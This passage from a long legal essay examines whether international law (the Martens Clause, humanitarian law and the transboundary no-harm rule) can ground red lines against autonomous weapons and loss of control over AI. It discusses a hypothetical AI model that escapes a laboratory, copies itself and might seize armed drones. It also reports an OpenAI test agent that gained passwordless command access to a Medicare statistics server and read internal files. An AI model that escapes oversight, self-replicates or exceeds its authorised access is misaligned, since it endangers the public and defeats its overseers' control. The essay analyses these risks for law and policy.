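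The Court looked for a prohibition of nuclear weapons in treaties, custom and the general rules of humanitarian law. It observed that states make weapons illegal by prohibiting them, so the lack of a rule authorising a weapon does not make it illegal. It added that states had so far outlawed weapons of mass destruction through specific instruments, most recently the BWC and CWC. By eleven votes to three, the judges found no comprehensive and universal prohibition of nuclear weapons as such.

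The Court found, by seven votes to seven with the president's casting vote, that using nuclear weapons would generally be contrary to humanitarian law. But it could not decide whether their use would be lawful in extreme self-defence, when a state's survival was at stake. It thought the use of nuclear weapons "scarcely reconcilable" with the rules on distinction and unnecessary suffering, but did not have enough evidence to conclude that every use would break them. The United Kingdom had suggested possible exceptions, such as using a low-yield weapon against warships on the high seas. Defenders of autonomous weapons make the same kind of argument when they give the example of using them against tanks in a remote desert.

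The Court never asked whether the public conscience condemned nuclear weapons, which should have been one of its main questions if the clause could prohibit a weapon by itself. That omission is not a ruling for the United Kingdom, but the Court's method fits the narrow and moderate readings much better than the broad one.

*Dissenting Opinion of Judge Shahabuddeen* (Shahabuddeen, 1996) sets out the case for the broad reading in detail. Shahabuddeen was one of the three judges who voted against the finding of no comprehensive prohibition. He argued that if the clause is a customary rule, as the Court accepted, it must require something of states, which it would not do if it only reminded them of other rules. He also relied on the word "remain", because civilians and combatants can remain under the protection of principles derived from humanity and conscience only if such principles already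 exist. Since established custom is enough to create a customary rule, he thought it improbable that a principle must satisfy all three of the clause's sources at once.

Shahabuddeen's historical evidence was that the senior Belgian delegate in 1899 had opposed some of the articles on occupation but announced after Martens's declaration that he could now vote for them. Custom would have protected the Belgians anyway, so Shahabuddeen inferred that the delegate expected the declaration to add something. This is reasonable evidence of what one delegate believed, but weaker evidence of what the great powers agreed to, as they may have accepted the wording because it required little of them.

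For autonomous weapons, the most important part of Shahabuddeen's dissent is his argument about risk. A court cannot predict the result of every possible use of a weapon, but he argued that it can instead establish that use carries certain risks and ask whether the public conscience accepts those risks in any circumstances. He drew a comparison with poison gas, which arguably disabled enemy soldiers more efficiently than some alternatives in the First World War, but which people found repugnant whatever its military advantage. An argument of this kind could support a red line, because it would not require weighing advantage against harm in each attack, which is the main limit of the proportionality rule. But it comes from a single judge's dissent, which has at most persuasive force.

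### Human Rights Watch's argument

Human Rights Watch wrote *Heed the Call* with Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic. Its subject is "fully autonomous weapons", meaning those that select and engage targets without meaningful human control, which is a narrower category than all weapons that operate without further human intervention. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. The clause applies where no specific treaty law exists, and no treaty deals specifically with fully autonomous weapons.
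2. The principles of humanity require compassion, legal and ethical judgement, and respect for human life and dignity. Weapons that kill without human control cannot meet these requirements.
3. The public conscience also rejects such weapons.
4. States must therefore ban their development, production and use.

The organisation describes all three readings of the clause and criticises the narrow one, but does not commit itself to the broad one. It concludes that the clause provides, at a minimum, factors for states to consider. This cautious conclusion is hard to reconcile with the publication's claim elsewhere that the clause makes a ban legally imperative, because a state can consider these factors and still decide against a ban.

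### Whether existing law leaves a gap

The legal scholars Michael Schmitt and Jeffrey Thurnher dispute the first premise. They argue that humanitarian law already covers autonomous weapons adequately through its general rules and, where they apply, the treaties on landmines, cluster munitions and incendiary weapons. If so, the clause has no gap to fill. Human Rights Watch replies that none of this law was written specifically for autonomous weapons.

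The argument depends largely on what it means for a treaty to cover a case. If the treaty has to mention the weapon, nearly every new weapon is uncovered, including a slightly improved rifle. But distinction and proportionality apply to every attack, so if general rules are enough, hardly any case is left uncovered. Neither answer is satisfactory, and the ICJ did not choose between them, relying instead on the general rules and the clause together.

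A more promising approach is to ask whether the existing rules settle the particular issue in dispute. Suppose an autonomous munition correctly identifies an enemy fighter who is not wounded or surrendering, with no civilians nearby. The fighter is a lawful target under humanitarian law, but no rule explicitly states whether a person must make the decision to kill him. This is arguably a gap, though a much smaller one than the absence of any law on autonomous weapons.

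A government could answer that the law permits whatever it does not prohibit. The ICRC's 1987 commentary on Additional Protocol I rejects that inference, because the clause is partly meant to stop people from assuming that anything treaties do not prohibit is allowed. But the ICJ still required a prohibition from some source. The first premise therefore gives campaigners a reason to consult the principles of humanity and public conscience, but it does not show that either can supply the prohibition.

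A new treaty that fills the gap in the law could also weaken the case for a ban. If the CCW's parties eventually adopt a binding protocol that allows autonomous weapons under certain conditions, governments could argue that a treaty now covers the matter and the Martens Clause no longer applies to it.

### Compassion and dignity

Human Rights Watch derives two requirements from the principles of humanity. The first is humane treatment, which it thinks depends on compassion and on the judgement to see how one can minimise harm. Machines cannot feel another person's pain, so they have no motive to spare anyone. It also cites research by a retired US Army Ranger, Dave Grossman, who found that soldiers strongly resist killing. (Historians dispute some of the wartime research behind that finding.)

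An obvious objection is that no weapon feels compassion, whether it is a shell or an autonomous munition. Human Rights Watch responds by treating fully autonomous weapons as actors that must themselves comply with the clause. That is mistaken, or at least unnecessary, because legal duties bind people and states. The better question is whether an army treats people humanely when it sends a weapon that will kill without anyone reconsidering.

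Put that way, the argument has some force. A soldier may lawfully shoot an enemy but decide not to, perhaps because the enemy is very young or obviously terrified. Software that attacks everyone who meets its criteria removes that possibility. But Human Rights Watch acknowledges that immunity to fear and anger has advantages, and if machines caused fewer wrongful deaths, an argument based on minimising harm would support using them.

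The second requirement, respect for human life and dignity, supports an objection that does not depend on the number of deaths. Christof Heyns, then the UN's special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, argued that letting machines decide when to use force reduces people to objects. The ICRC has similarly said that how someone dies, including how the decision was made, matters as well as whether they die. On this view, using even a perfectly accurate machine to kill a fighter would wrong the fighter, because no human had considered the value of the fighter's life.

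It is hard to explain why the dignity objection does not also condemn much accepted warfare. An artillery crew firing at a position eight kilometres away does not consider the worth of each soldier there. If dignity requires someone to think about each victim individually, the crew violates it. If a person's decision to attack that position is enough, then perhaps so is a commander's decision to attack any fighters found in a small area during the next fifteen minutes. A defender of the objection can reply that the crew at least knows of a particular group it has chosen to attack, whereas the commander leaves that choice to software. This difference is real but one of degree, and it is hard to tell from the principles of humanity where the line should be.

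The legal basis is also uncertain. Human Rights Watch takes the idea of dignity largely from human rights instruments, such as the Universal Declaration of Human Rights and the African Charter on Human and Peoples' Rights, none of which addresses whether a machine may select a lawful target in war. Dignity also does not explain why the ban should include the munition that searches only for radars. Human Rights Watch rejects limiting the ban to certain places partly because civilian property may be present even where civilians are not, but damaging property does not treat its owner as an object. The dignity argument fits the ICRC's proposed ban on weapons that target people better than it fits a ban on all fully autonomous weapons.

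### Evidence of the public conscience

Human Rights Watch treats opinion polls, statements by experts and organisations, and government positions as evidence of the public conscience. All four surveys it cites found majorities against autonomous weapons.

| Survey | Who answered | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Charli Carpenter, 2013 | 1,000 Americans, in a nationally representative online poll | 55 per cent opposed the trend towards using them |
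| Open Roboethics Initiative, 2015 | More than 1,000 people from 54 countries | 56 per cent opposed developing and using them |
| Ipsos, 2017 | 11,500 people in 25 countries | 56 per cent opposed using them |
| Belgian survey, 2018 | About 1,000 Belgians | 60 per cent wanted Belgium to support efforts towards a ban, and 23 per cent disagreed |

Ipsos repeated its survey for the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots. It found 61 per cent opposed in 26 countries in December 2018, and 62 per cent in 28 countries two years later. The results are fairly consistent, given that the questions differed.

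The surveys are weaker evidence of what conscience dictates. A majority of 56 per cent leaves a large minority who support the weapons or have no opinion. Opinion also differs widely between countries. In the 2017 Ipsos survey, 69 per cent of Russians were opposed, but 60 per cent of Indians and 47 per cent of Chinese respondents were in favour. India and China have about a third of the world's population, so a survey that weighted countries by population might not have found a global majority against the weapons. The Open Roboethics survey had an average of fewer than about 20 respondents per country, far too few to represent national opinion.

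Human Rights Watch highlights that 73 per cent of active-duty military personnel in Carpenter's poll opposed the weapons. This figure deserves little weight. Well under 1 per cent of American adults are on active duty, so a representative sample of 1,000 would include only a handful of them unless the pollster deliberately recruited more.

Another problem is that people may oppose autonomous weapons for reasons that aren't moral. In the Open Roboethics survey, 34 per cent of all respondents rejected the weapons mainly because they believed humans should always make life-and-death decisions. Others worried that the weapons would be unreliable or would spread, and better engineering or export controls might resolve those concerns.

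The political scientist Michael Horowitz tested how firm such opposition is. In a 2016 article, he noted that earlier surveys had asked Americans about autonomous weapons in the abstract, and he reported two experiments that described different circumstances to respondents. People became more supportive of developing the weapons when they learned that other countries or armed groups were doing so, and considerably more willing to use them when this would protect American troops. Many respondents were weighing advantages and disadvantages, which a red line is supposed to rule out.

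Campaigners could fairly respond that fear is a poor guide to conscience. A similar experiment might raise support for torture by describing a bomb about to explode, and few people would conclude that the ban on torture had lost its moral basis. But this response also weakens the original polls. If researchers must discard answers that reflect fear or self-interest, they need a way to identify the answers that reflect conscience, and they cannot do that by simply asking whether people are in support or opposed.

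Sparrow doubted for similar reasons that polls could carry much weight. He noted on the ICRC's blog that the relevant public is global, that answers change with the wording, that few respondents know much about the weapons, and that opinion can shift quickly. Human Rights Watch accepts that polls are insufficient and gives more weight to experts, who have usually thought about the subject for longer. Its examples include an open letter that 116 technology company founders signed in 2017 and a protest by more than 3,000 Google employees against a Pentagon project. These show that many informed people object strongly, but not how many disagree with them, because supporters of autonomous weapons rarely write open letters. Sparrow had the opposite worry, that experts on new weapons tend to come from the powerful countries developing them and are often close to the armed forces.

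Governments are probably the best source of evidence about the public conscience, since they answer for whole populations and can be held to what they say. By April 2018, 26 states had called for a ban, although China's call covered only use. The African Group had described giving life-and-death decisions to machines as "inhumane, abhorrent, repugnant, and against public conscience". Human Rights Watch also counted the many states that insisted on human control as support for a ban, reasoning that requiring control effectively bans weapons that lack it. Later negotiations have not supported this reasoning. Russia, for example, accepts the importance of human control but opposes binding rules.

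UN votes can be treated as evidence of customary law or of the public conscience. In 1996 the ICJ was looking for customary law, and it gave little weight to repeated General Assembly resolutions that declared nuclear weapons illegal. Many states had voted against them or abstained, and those in favor had asked for a convention, which showed that they wanted a further step. The October 2026 vote on autonomous weapons also called for a further step, this time negotiations. Shahabuddeen would have treated the nuclear votes as evidence of the public conscience. On that approach, the small number of votes against resolutions on autonomous weapons considerably strengthens the argument for a ban. But he relied on resolutions such as one from 1983 that condemned nuclear war as contrary to human conscience, and a call to negotiate expresses moral rejection less directly.

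Sparrow proposed a different test. He distinguished "the conscience of the public", a sum of individual opinions, from "the public conscience", which he understood as the outcome of open and inclusive debate in which people have to give reasons. He thought that having to give reasons can move participants away from narrow self-interest, and that it would make the content of the clause definite enough to support the broad reading. If such a debate condemned autonomous weapons, their use might then be illegal under existing law, though he did not claim that this had happened.

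This is a more attractive account of conscience than a poll, but it is hard to apply because no institution can declare the debate finished, and powerful states can use a consensus rule to prolong the official part of it. The most extensive debate so far, in the CCW's expert group, produced agreement on the need for human judgement and control but not on a ban. If that result is evidence of the public conscience, it supports requiring human control more than it supports the third premise.

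### What follows on each reading

On the narrow reading, the clause does not change the army's legal obligations in the munition case. The United States adopted this reading in 2015, when it told other CCW parties that the clause does not prohibit any particular weapon. It did accept that humanity and public conscience provide a relevant framework for discussing the ethics of automation in warfare.

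The moderate reading could matter in practice where Additional Protocol I is unclear, for example on how closely an army must watch a munition after launch. If lawyers resolve such doubts in favour of humanity, a six-hour unsupervised search becomes harder to defend, and limits on time and area look more like legal requirements than good practice. It does not strengthen the case against a short, well-tested attack on people who are clearly lawful targets, because the rules there are clear.

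Only the broad reading could make the munition unlawful simply because it selects people to kill. Even on that reading, the clause protects people in armed conflict and does not obviously forbid a state to develop or produce a weapon it has not used. Human Rights Watch's proposed ban covers development and production, so it would still need a treaty. The General Assembly could ask the ICJ for an advisory opinion on the question, as it did for nuclear weapons, and the CCW's consensus rule could not prevent it. Such a request would be risky for the campaign. If the court again found no comprehensive prohibition, opponents of a treaty could cite its opinion as authority, although the finding might also persuade some governments that a treaty is necessary.

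The clause has succeeded most clearly as a reason for making new law. In the early 1990s the ICRC and others argued that weapons designed to blind soldiers were socially unacceptable, and the ICRC campaigned with photographs of men blinded by gas in the First World War. In 1995, before armies had used blinding lasers widely, the CCW's parties adopted a protocol banning them. The protocol binds the states that adopted it, even if they disagree about the clause's legal effect. But autonomous weapons are a much broader class than lasers designed to blind, and the governments that now resist binding rules probably expect far more military benefit from them.

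## Whether humanitarian law reaches a loss of control over AI

The arguments from distinction, proportionality and the Martens Clause all depend on there being a war, and there is none in the escaped-model case. An advocate using humanitarian law against loss of control must therefore show that it applies. The rules on attacks apply only if there is an armed conflict and a party to it is carrying out an attack using a means or method of warfare.

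### The four conditions

No central authority decides whether an armed conflict exists. The ICRC's *How is the term "armed conflict" defined in international humanitarian law?* (2024) explains that this depends on the facts, not on whether anyone has declared war. Between states, any resort to armed force is enough, however brief, but the acts of private persons count only if they act on behalf of a state. Where one side is not a state, it must be an organised group and the violence must be sufficiently intense. A single use of force is extremely unlikely to be intense enough.

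The model's escape meets neither test, because no state has used force and no organised group is fighting. Suppose the copies later cut off a hospital's electricity and patients die. This would still not start an international armed conflict, because no state is behind the escape. Experts generally accept that a cyber operation can start such a conflict if its physical effects resemble those of conventional weapons, and the law is unsettled for operations that only disable computers, but both points concern one state's operations against another. Even if some of the copies were on servers in a country with an unrelated war, humanitarian law would not apply to what they did, because it governs only conduct connected with the conflict.

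The remaining conditions are not met either. The company is neither a state nor an armed group. Ford, in *Autonomous Weapons and International Law*, defines weapons as instruments intended to damage, destroy or injure, and nobody intended the model for that. He also shows that autonomy alone does not raise questions under the law of war, even in military equipment. The American surveillance aircraft Global Hawk, for example, can navigate and refuel without a pilot, but it is unarmed. Additional Protocol I defines attacks as acts of violence against the adversary, and the company has no adversary.

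A few humanitarian law duties apply in peacetime. The Geneva Conventions require states to respect them and ensure respect for them "in all circumstances", which includes preparations such as training soldiers. The ICRC also counts as humanitarian law the treaties that forbid states to stockpile anti-personnel mines, cluster munitions, and biological and chemical weapons at any time. These stockpiling bans, however, exist because states agreed to ban particular kinds of weapons.

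The duty to review new weapons does not apply to a company training a general-purpose model, because the company is not a state and is not making a weapon. If an army later wanted to use the model to select targets, its government would have to review it, but by then copies might already have escaped human control.

### Three variants

The result depends heavily on who released the system and in what circumstances.

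| Condition | Civilian laboratory in peacetime | Military cyber agent in wartime | Military system that fires without an order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does an armed conflict exist? | No | Yes | Disputed |
| Is a party to it acting? | No | Yes | Yes, if a conflict exists |
| Is it using a means of warfare? | No | Yes | Yes, if a conflict exists |
| Is there an attack? | No | Yes, if the agent causes physical damage; disputed if it only disrupts | Yes, if a conflict exists |

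The original case, in which a model escapes from a civilian laboratory, stays outside humanitarian law however much harm the copies do. It resembles the spread of ordinary malware, which the ICRC says has travelled around the globe and affected essential services primarily outside armed conflicts. The ICRC limited its position paper on cyber operations to those that take place during armed conflicts.

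In the wartime variant, an army releases an AI agent to destroy equipment on an enemy supply network. The agent finds routes its operators did not foresee and damages machines in hospitals and neutral ports, and the operators can no longer stop it. This case meets all four conditions. If the operators could not limit the agent's effects as the law requires, releasing it was an indiscriminate attack under Article 51(4). According to SecurityWeek, the ICRC has likewise told civilian hackers in wartime not to use tools that spread automatically and cause indiscriminate damage.

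The army could not easily escape responsibility by arguing that nobody chose the later targets. Albader (2023), in *Exploring the Applicability of Force Majeure for AI Mistakes in Armed Conflict*, considers that argument weak because states are responsible for the malfunctions of their own weapons. Castel and Castel, however, suggest in *The Road to Artificial Super-Intelligence* that victims might find it difficult or even impossible to attribute the acts of fully autonomous machines to a state that no longer had direct and effective control over them.

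Albader's view is more convincing for military systems. The rule Castel and Castel cite deals with persons who are not part of the state but act on its instructions or under its control. A cyber agent is not a separate person, and the army itself decided to release it. Buchan and Tsagourias (2020) similarly stress that autonomous cyber weapons are not independent of the humans who program and deploy them. Victims may still struggle to prove which army released the agent.

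Even here, though, humanitarian law does not prohibit loss of control as such. Stuxnet, a worm that damaged Iranian uranium centrifuges, infected many thousands of other computers but was built to do physical damage only where it found a particular industrial set-up. An AI agent could similarly spread beyond anyone's control while harming only military equipment. Its release would cross a red line on loss of control without necessarily breaking the rules on attacks. If the agent were still running after the war, the CCW's protocol on clearing remnants of war would not apply, because it covers only explosives. The ICRC has asked states to assess whether increasingly autonomous cyber capabilities need limits beyond existing law, according to CADE's *ICRC calls for stronger application of international humanitarian law to cyber operations*.

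The most disputed case is a system that starts the fighting. Suppose a coastal missile battery in automatic mode mistakes a neighbouring state's warship for an attacker and sinks it without an order to fire. Ford argues that autonomy is unlikely to affect when an international armed conflict begins. He writes that a military system is at most an organ or agent of the state, so its acts are the state's even when they are entirely unpredictable.

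But an act can be attributable to a state without starting a conflict. According to the ICRC, the force must be a hostile act and not the result of a mistake, which is why accidental fire between allies does not put them at war. The state could call the sinking such a mistake. Its neighbour could reply that the state had deliberately switched on a battery that would fire at whatever it classified as an attacker, so the state intended to use force and was wrong only about the target. The neighbour's argument would be weaker if the battery had malfunctioned and launched a missile at random.

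Lawyers also disagree about whether one-sided force is enough for humanitarian law to apply. The ICRC says it is. Askary and Hosseinnejad (2026) call this "first shot" approach the dominant interpretation, though they reject it for targeted killings of military personnel in a third state. The University of Birmingham's *Confuse the law, protect the aggressor* rejects the ICRC's interpretation more generally. On that view, humanitarian law might apply only once the neighbour fought back.

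This dispute matters less for a red line than it seems. A warship is a military objective, so sinking one with no civilians nearby may comply with every rule on attacks. The UN Charter governs whether the state was allowed to use force. Humanitarian law is meant to protect the victims of a war regardless of who started it, so it would be a poor basis for forbidding machines to start one.

The question is harder still when the AI does not belong to a state. If copies of an escaped civilian model took over armed drones and fought a government for months, the violence could be intense enough for a non-international armed conflict, but it is unclear whether the copies would be an organised armed group. The usual indicators include a command structure, access to weapons, a unified strategy and an ability to speak with one voice. No single indicator is essential, and well-coordinated copies might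 meet several.

Radin and Coats suggested in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and the Threshold of Non-International Armed Conflict* (2016) that extensive reliance on autonomous weapons could affect whether an armed group counts as organised. Ford agreed, and gave the example of one fighter controlling dozens of systems that replace hundreds or thousands of combatants. In both accounts people still lead the group. The ICRC explains that a party must be organised so that it can make its members obey the law, and it is unclear who could do that for the AI copies. International criminal law would not help, since the International Criminal Court can try only natural persons, as Castel and Castel note.

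Advocates may not want to win this argument. Radin and Coats observe that some states now see the law of non-international armed conflict as giving them more flexibility than peacetime human rights law. A government that could treat an escaped model as an enemy might argue that data centres hosting copies of it were military objectives, and that destroying them would be proportionate even if some civilians died.

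### Considerations of humanity in peacetime

One way around these conditions is to apply the principles behind humanitarian law in peacetime. The best authority for this is the International Court of Justice's 1949 judgment in the Corfu Channel case, which arose after mines in Albanian waters damaged British warships. The Court held that Albania had a duty to warn shipping about the minefield. It based this duty on general principles, including "elementary considerations of humanity, even more exacting in peace than in war", rather than on the 1907 Hague convention on naval mines, which applied in wartime.

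An advocate could argue as follows:

1. The Martens Clause protects people under the principles of humanity when no specific rule does.
2. The Corfu Channel judgment shows that considerations of humanity bind states in peacetime too, and more strictly.
3. A state that allows a company to lose control of a dangerous AI system disregards those considerations.
4. The state therefore has a duty to prevent the loss of control.

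The judgment supports the second premise, because the Court found that a treaty on warfare did not apply and still held a state to a duty based partly on humanity. It does not show that the Martens Clause applies in peacetime. The clause in Additional Protocol I protects "civilians and combatants", which are categories from the law of war. Sparrow, writing on the ICRC's blog, acknowledged that the "principles of humanity" have a specific meaning in this context: the methods and means available to warring parties are not unlimited. If the first premise uses that meaning, combining it with the judgment changes the meaning of "humanity" partway through the argument.

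Later uses of the Court's phrase "elementary considerations of humanity" also concerned war. The Court used it in its 1986 judgment on American support for armed groups fighting Nicaragua's government, to describe the minimum rules for armed conflicts in the Geneva Conventions. It used the phrase again in the Nuclear Weapons opinion to explain why so many states had joined the humanitarian treaties. The ICRC's rules for hackers likewise described these considerations as obligations on everyone conducting operations "in the context of an armed conflict".

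The third premise is the weakest. The Court based Albania's duty to warn others of a known danger partly on considerations of humanity, but also on the freedom of maritime communication and a state's obligation not to knowingly let its territory be used for acts contrary to other states' rights. In the escaped-model case, the closest parallel would be a government that knew the escaped copies endangered people abroad and told nobody. The judgment can plausibly be read as requiring that government to give a warning. But this duty would arise only after control had been lost, and it would not oblige the government to stop companies from building models that might escape. The obligation concerning territory better supports a duty of prevention, but it belongs to the law on harm between states.

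### Borrowing meaningful human control

The other way to extend humanitarian reasoning is to borrow the idea of meaningful human control, which campaigners already apply to weapons. A red line on loss of control seems to require the same thing, but the similar wording can be misleading. The ICRC (2026) was writing about weapons in armed conflict when it warned about the "potential loss of human control over the use of force".

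Control over a use of force differs from a lasting ability to correct or stop a system. The fifteen-minute radar hunt could count as under meaningful human control even if nobody could recall the munition after launch, because the search would soon end. A model that can copy itself may run indefinitely, and limits on time and area cannot keep it under control unless people can enforce them on every copy.

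People can also have lasting control over an AI system without controlling each of its acts. A company may be able to shut down a chatbot within seconds even though nobody there has approved, or could have predicted, most of its answers. Conversely, officers might control each use of force but not the targeting system that recommends it. They could make a well-informed decision about every strike while the system has copied itself across military networks and nobody can remove it.

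The best argument for borrowing the idea starts from the reasons for requiring control over weapons. One reason is unpredictability, which is why the ICRC (2022) recommended banning some autonomous weapons.

Developers of advanced AI have a similar problem if they cannot foresee what a model will do outside the laboratory. Radin and Coats think the demand for meaningful human control probably arose partly because weapons become harder to predict as they operate with more autonomy, in more complex surroundings and for longer. A general-purpose model that runs for months on the open internet operates under similar conditions.

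The other shared concern is responsibility. Anyone who must obey a rule has to keep enough control over their tools to obey it. This principle makes sense for a laboratory in peacetime as much as for an army at war.

But the principle depends on a separate legal rule. The rules on attacks provide one for a commander, whereas meaningful human control, as Radin and Coats note, is not itself a legal concept. The rules on attacks do not bind a company in peacetime, so they do not determine how much control it must keep. Applying them to the company is an analogy, which may persuade states to adopt a new rule but does not show that one exists. If another body of law obliges a state to protect people from dangerous AI, losing control may well breach that obligation, but the obligation would come from that law rather than from humanitarian law.

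The analogy also relies on a standard that is unsettled even for weapons. An advocate who applies the ICRC's proposals to general AI is drawing largely on a treaty that states have not yet agreed on.

Castel and Castel also moved from weapons to general AI. They wanted autonomous weapons kept under human control at all times if states did not ban them. They considered a comparable ban on superintelligence but thought it unlikely, because powerful states would want the economic advantages. They proposed instead that states treat superintelligence as the common heritage of mankind, with an international authority licensing and controlling its developers. Their model was the deep seabed regime, which states created through a treaty, the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea.

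## The duty to prevent harm across borders

Under the customary no-harm rule, a state must make reasonable efforts to prevent activities under its control from causing significant harm to other states. The rule avoids the main obstacle to using humanitarian law against loss of control, because it applies in peacetime and reaches companies through their governments. Courts have mostly applied it to pollution. If it also covers software, governments already have a duty to supervise companies whose models might escape human control.

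### From a smelter to the climate

In the 1920s and 1930s, sulphur dioxide from a privately owned smelter at Trail, in British Columbia, drifted over the border and damaged farms and forests in Washington State. The Trail Smelter tribunal held in 1941 that no state has the right to use its territory, or let others use it, in a way that causes serious injury by fumes in another state. It required clear and convincing evidence of the injury. The tribunal limited the smelter's emissions and required monitoring, and Canada had to make the company comply. The award helps campaigners for AI red lines because it made a state responsible for controlling a private company's pollution, but it regulated the smelter rather than closing it.

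In its Corfu Channel judgment of 1949, the International Court of Justice held that a state must not knowingly let anyone use its territory for acts contrary to other states' rights, a duty that extends beyond cross-border air pollution. The Court did not presume that Albania knew about the mines just because they lay in Albanian waters. It inferred Albania's knowledge from circumstantial evidence that nobody could have laid them without Albania noticing.

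Pulp Mills (2010) concerned factories that Uruguay had authorised on the river it shares with Argentina. The Court traced the duty of prevention to "the due diligence required of a State in its territory", a passage quoted in *Harm Prevention Rules Applicable to the Global Commons* (Brunnée and Schrijver, 2023). Due diligence included enforcing suitable rules against private operators. The Court also held that general international law requires an environmental impact assessment when a planned industrial activity may cause significant harm across a border. It found that Uruguay had broken its duties under a river treaty to notify and negotiate, but that Argentina had not proved unlawful pollution. The mill that had opened stayed open.

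In July 2025 the International Court of Justice gave an advisory opinion on climate change. Its inquiry included the conduct of private actors within a state's jurisdiction or effective control. The law firm Freshfields, in *ICJ issues landmark Advisory Opinion on States’ legal obligations*, reads the opinion as obliging states to regulate such actors. *A landmark climate verdict*, a summary by the law firm Gilbert + Tobin, reports that states owe the international community as a whole the duty to prevent significant transboundary harm. Even a state that has suffered no special damage can therefore object to a breach.

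The advisory opinion is not binding, but it was unanimous, which the American Society of International Law notes had happened only four times before. It shows that the duty can cover harm that comes from many companies and affects every country, but it concerned the climate system and other parts of the environment. Of the four decisions discussed here, only Corfu Channel did not concern pollution.

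### The 2001 articles on hazardous activities

The International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts that codifies and develops international law, set out the most detailed version of the duty in the 19 articles of *Prevention of Transboundary Harm from Hazardous Activities* (2001). States had not turned the articles into a treaty by 2015, according to the Commission's *Prevention of transboundary damage from hazardous activities*, so the articles bind states only where they reflect customary international law.

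The International Law Commission's 2001 articles on preventing transboundary harm cover lawful activities that risk causing significant harm to other countries through their physical consequences. The Commission decided against listing the activities, partly because new technology would soon make a list out of date. Harm is significant if it has a real and measurable effect on something such as health, property or industry. It must be more than detectable but need not be serious.

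The definition of risk covers both a high probability of significant harm and a low probability of disastrous harm. The Commission described risk as the combined effect of an accident's probability and its magnitude. It gave no formula, but multiplying the two is a simple way to compare cases.

| Chance of an accident | Deaths abroad if it happens | Chance times deaths | Within the definition? |
|---|---|---|---|
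| 50% | 20 | 10 | Yes, as a likely significant harm |
| 0.1% | 1,000,000 | 1,000 | Yes, as an unlikely disaster |
| 0.1% | 20 | 0.02 | Probably not |

Nobody can measure the chance that an AI model will escape and kill a million people, but this uncertainty matters much less for the definition than for a government deciding which precautions are worth their cost. If informed estimates ranged from 0.001 per cent to 10 per cent, expected deaths would range from 10 to 100,000, and even the lowest figure equals the one in the first row.

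Assessing activities one at a time can also hide the total risk. Suppose five companies each run a 0.1 per cent risk of disaster every year. If the risks are independent, the chance of at least one disaster within ten years is about 5 per cent, even though no government has approved a project with an annual risk above 0.1 per cent.

A state must require prior authorisation for hazardous activities on its territory, including those that have already begun. It must base its decision on an assessment of the possible harm abroad. If the assessment shows a risk of significant harm, the state must notify the countries likely to be affected, give them the relevant technical information, and wait up to six months for their response before deciding. Any of them can ask for consultations. A country that was not notified but has reasonable grounds for concern can also start this process, and the other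 state may then have to suspend the activity for a reasonable period. But no country has a veto, so if the consultations fail, the activity can go ahead as long as the authorising state takes the others' interests into account.

A state must exercise due diligence at all times, which the International Law Commission described as the care expected of a good government. The required care increases with the hazard and changes with scientific knowledge. After a fire at a Sandoz chemical warehouse polluted the Rhine in 1986, the Swiss government acknowledged that it had not regulated the industry adequately.

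A government cannot excuse itself by pointing to gaps in its own law. In the Alabama arbitration of 1872, over warships that British shipyards had built for the Confederacy, the tribunal criticised Britain for overlooking its duty to amend insufficient laws. If the rule applies to AI at all, a government with no power to inspect an AI company would be in a similar position.

### Applying the duty to an escaped model

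In the escaped-model case, a state that wanted compensation from the company's home state would have to establish four things:

1. The company's work carried a risk of significant harm abroad, of a kind that the rule covers.
2. The home state knew about the risk or should have known.
3. It did not take the precautions that a reasonable government would have taken.
4. Significant harm resulted.

The escape alone would cross the red line, but it would not satisfy the last condition. Idle copies on foreign servers may use a little of somebody's computing power, but they do not measurably damage health or industry.

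A state may breach the duty before any damage occurs, for example by failing to assess a risk. In 2015 the International Court of Justice held that Costa Rica had broken general international law by building a road along a border river without an environmental impact assessment, although Nicaragua had not proved significant harm. A government that let a company train a dangerous model without any assessment might similarly be in breach even if the copies did no damage. Sulyok (2025) writes in *Can International Law Limit Our Technological Imagination?* that no judgment has yet found a breach of the duty's preventive side without material harm, which seems too strong given the 2015 ruling.

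The second condition is easier to meet. The Commission judged risk by what a properly informed observer knew or ought to have known, so a government cannot use its own ignorance as a defence. Governments that signed the Paris Declaration would find it especially hard to call loss of control unforeseeable, since the declaration covers it.

The third condition depends on what the government did. If it had no system for authorising or assessing advanced models, its conduct would be hard to call diligent. If it had licensed the company, tested the model and inspected the safeguards, it would probably have met its duty, even though the model escaped.

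The countries hosting the copies may have duties too, because the hazardous activity is now also happening on their territory. *Articles on Prevention of Transboundary Harm from Hazardous Activities* (Pemmaraju, 2023), by the Commission's former special rapporteur, describes a dispute about a similar problem. After the gas disaster at an American-controlled chemical plant in Bhopal, developing countries objected to being held responsible for risks that foreign companies managed and that the countries themselves could not assess. They were not satisfied with an earlier draft that would have presumed a state knew about the risks on its territory. A country with a foreign-owned data centre could raise the same objection. But once it learned about the copies, it would have to do what it reasonably could to shut them down and warn others.

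The Commission's procedure fits AI less well than its general duty of care does. The Commission expected most activities to involve a few states, such as neighbours on a river, whereas an escaped model could affect any country with an internet connection. Waiting six months for replies would also severely restrict companies that release several models a year. And a government may withhold information vital to national security or to protecting industrial secrets, which could cover much of what other countries would need to evaluate an AI model.

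The legal scholar Jon Truby has used the duty to argue for emergency planning. According to the Centre for International Law's *We Need a Plan for When Superintelligent AI Breaks Loose*, he wants a UN-backed framework with warning signs, shutdown measures and a single authorised channel for communicating with an escaped system. The duty supports emergency planning better than it supports a ban, because the 2001 articles also require contingency plans and prompt warnings in an emergency.

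### The Medicare portal

A much milder incident in June 2026 shows how the duty might work in practice. In an internal OpenAI test, an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks on its own, had to research medical spending. The agent lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*. After failing to get non-public data from an Australian health institute, it turned to a statistics portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance. It found a way to run commands on the server without a password, read parts of internal files, and created a small test file. This was unauthorised access but not a full loss of control, because OpenAI could presumably have stopped the agent if anyone had noticed.

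OpenAI apparently did not know about the breach in June, but it did know that it was running an agent with fewer safeguards on the open internet. Its security team had documented the breach by 12 August, almost eight weeks after it happened, following a review of billions of agent runs. On 10 September, OpenAI emailed an address that Medicare's operator uses for security tips from the public. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told a parliamentary inquiry that the company had wanted to understand more of the facts first but should have informed those affected much sooner (Information Age, *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*). He agreed that Australia might never have discovered the breach if OpenAI had not reported it.

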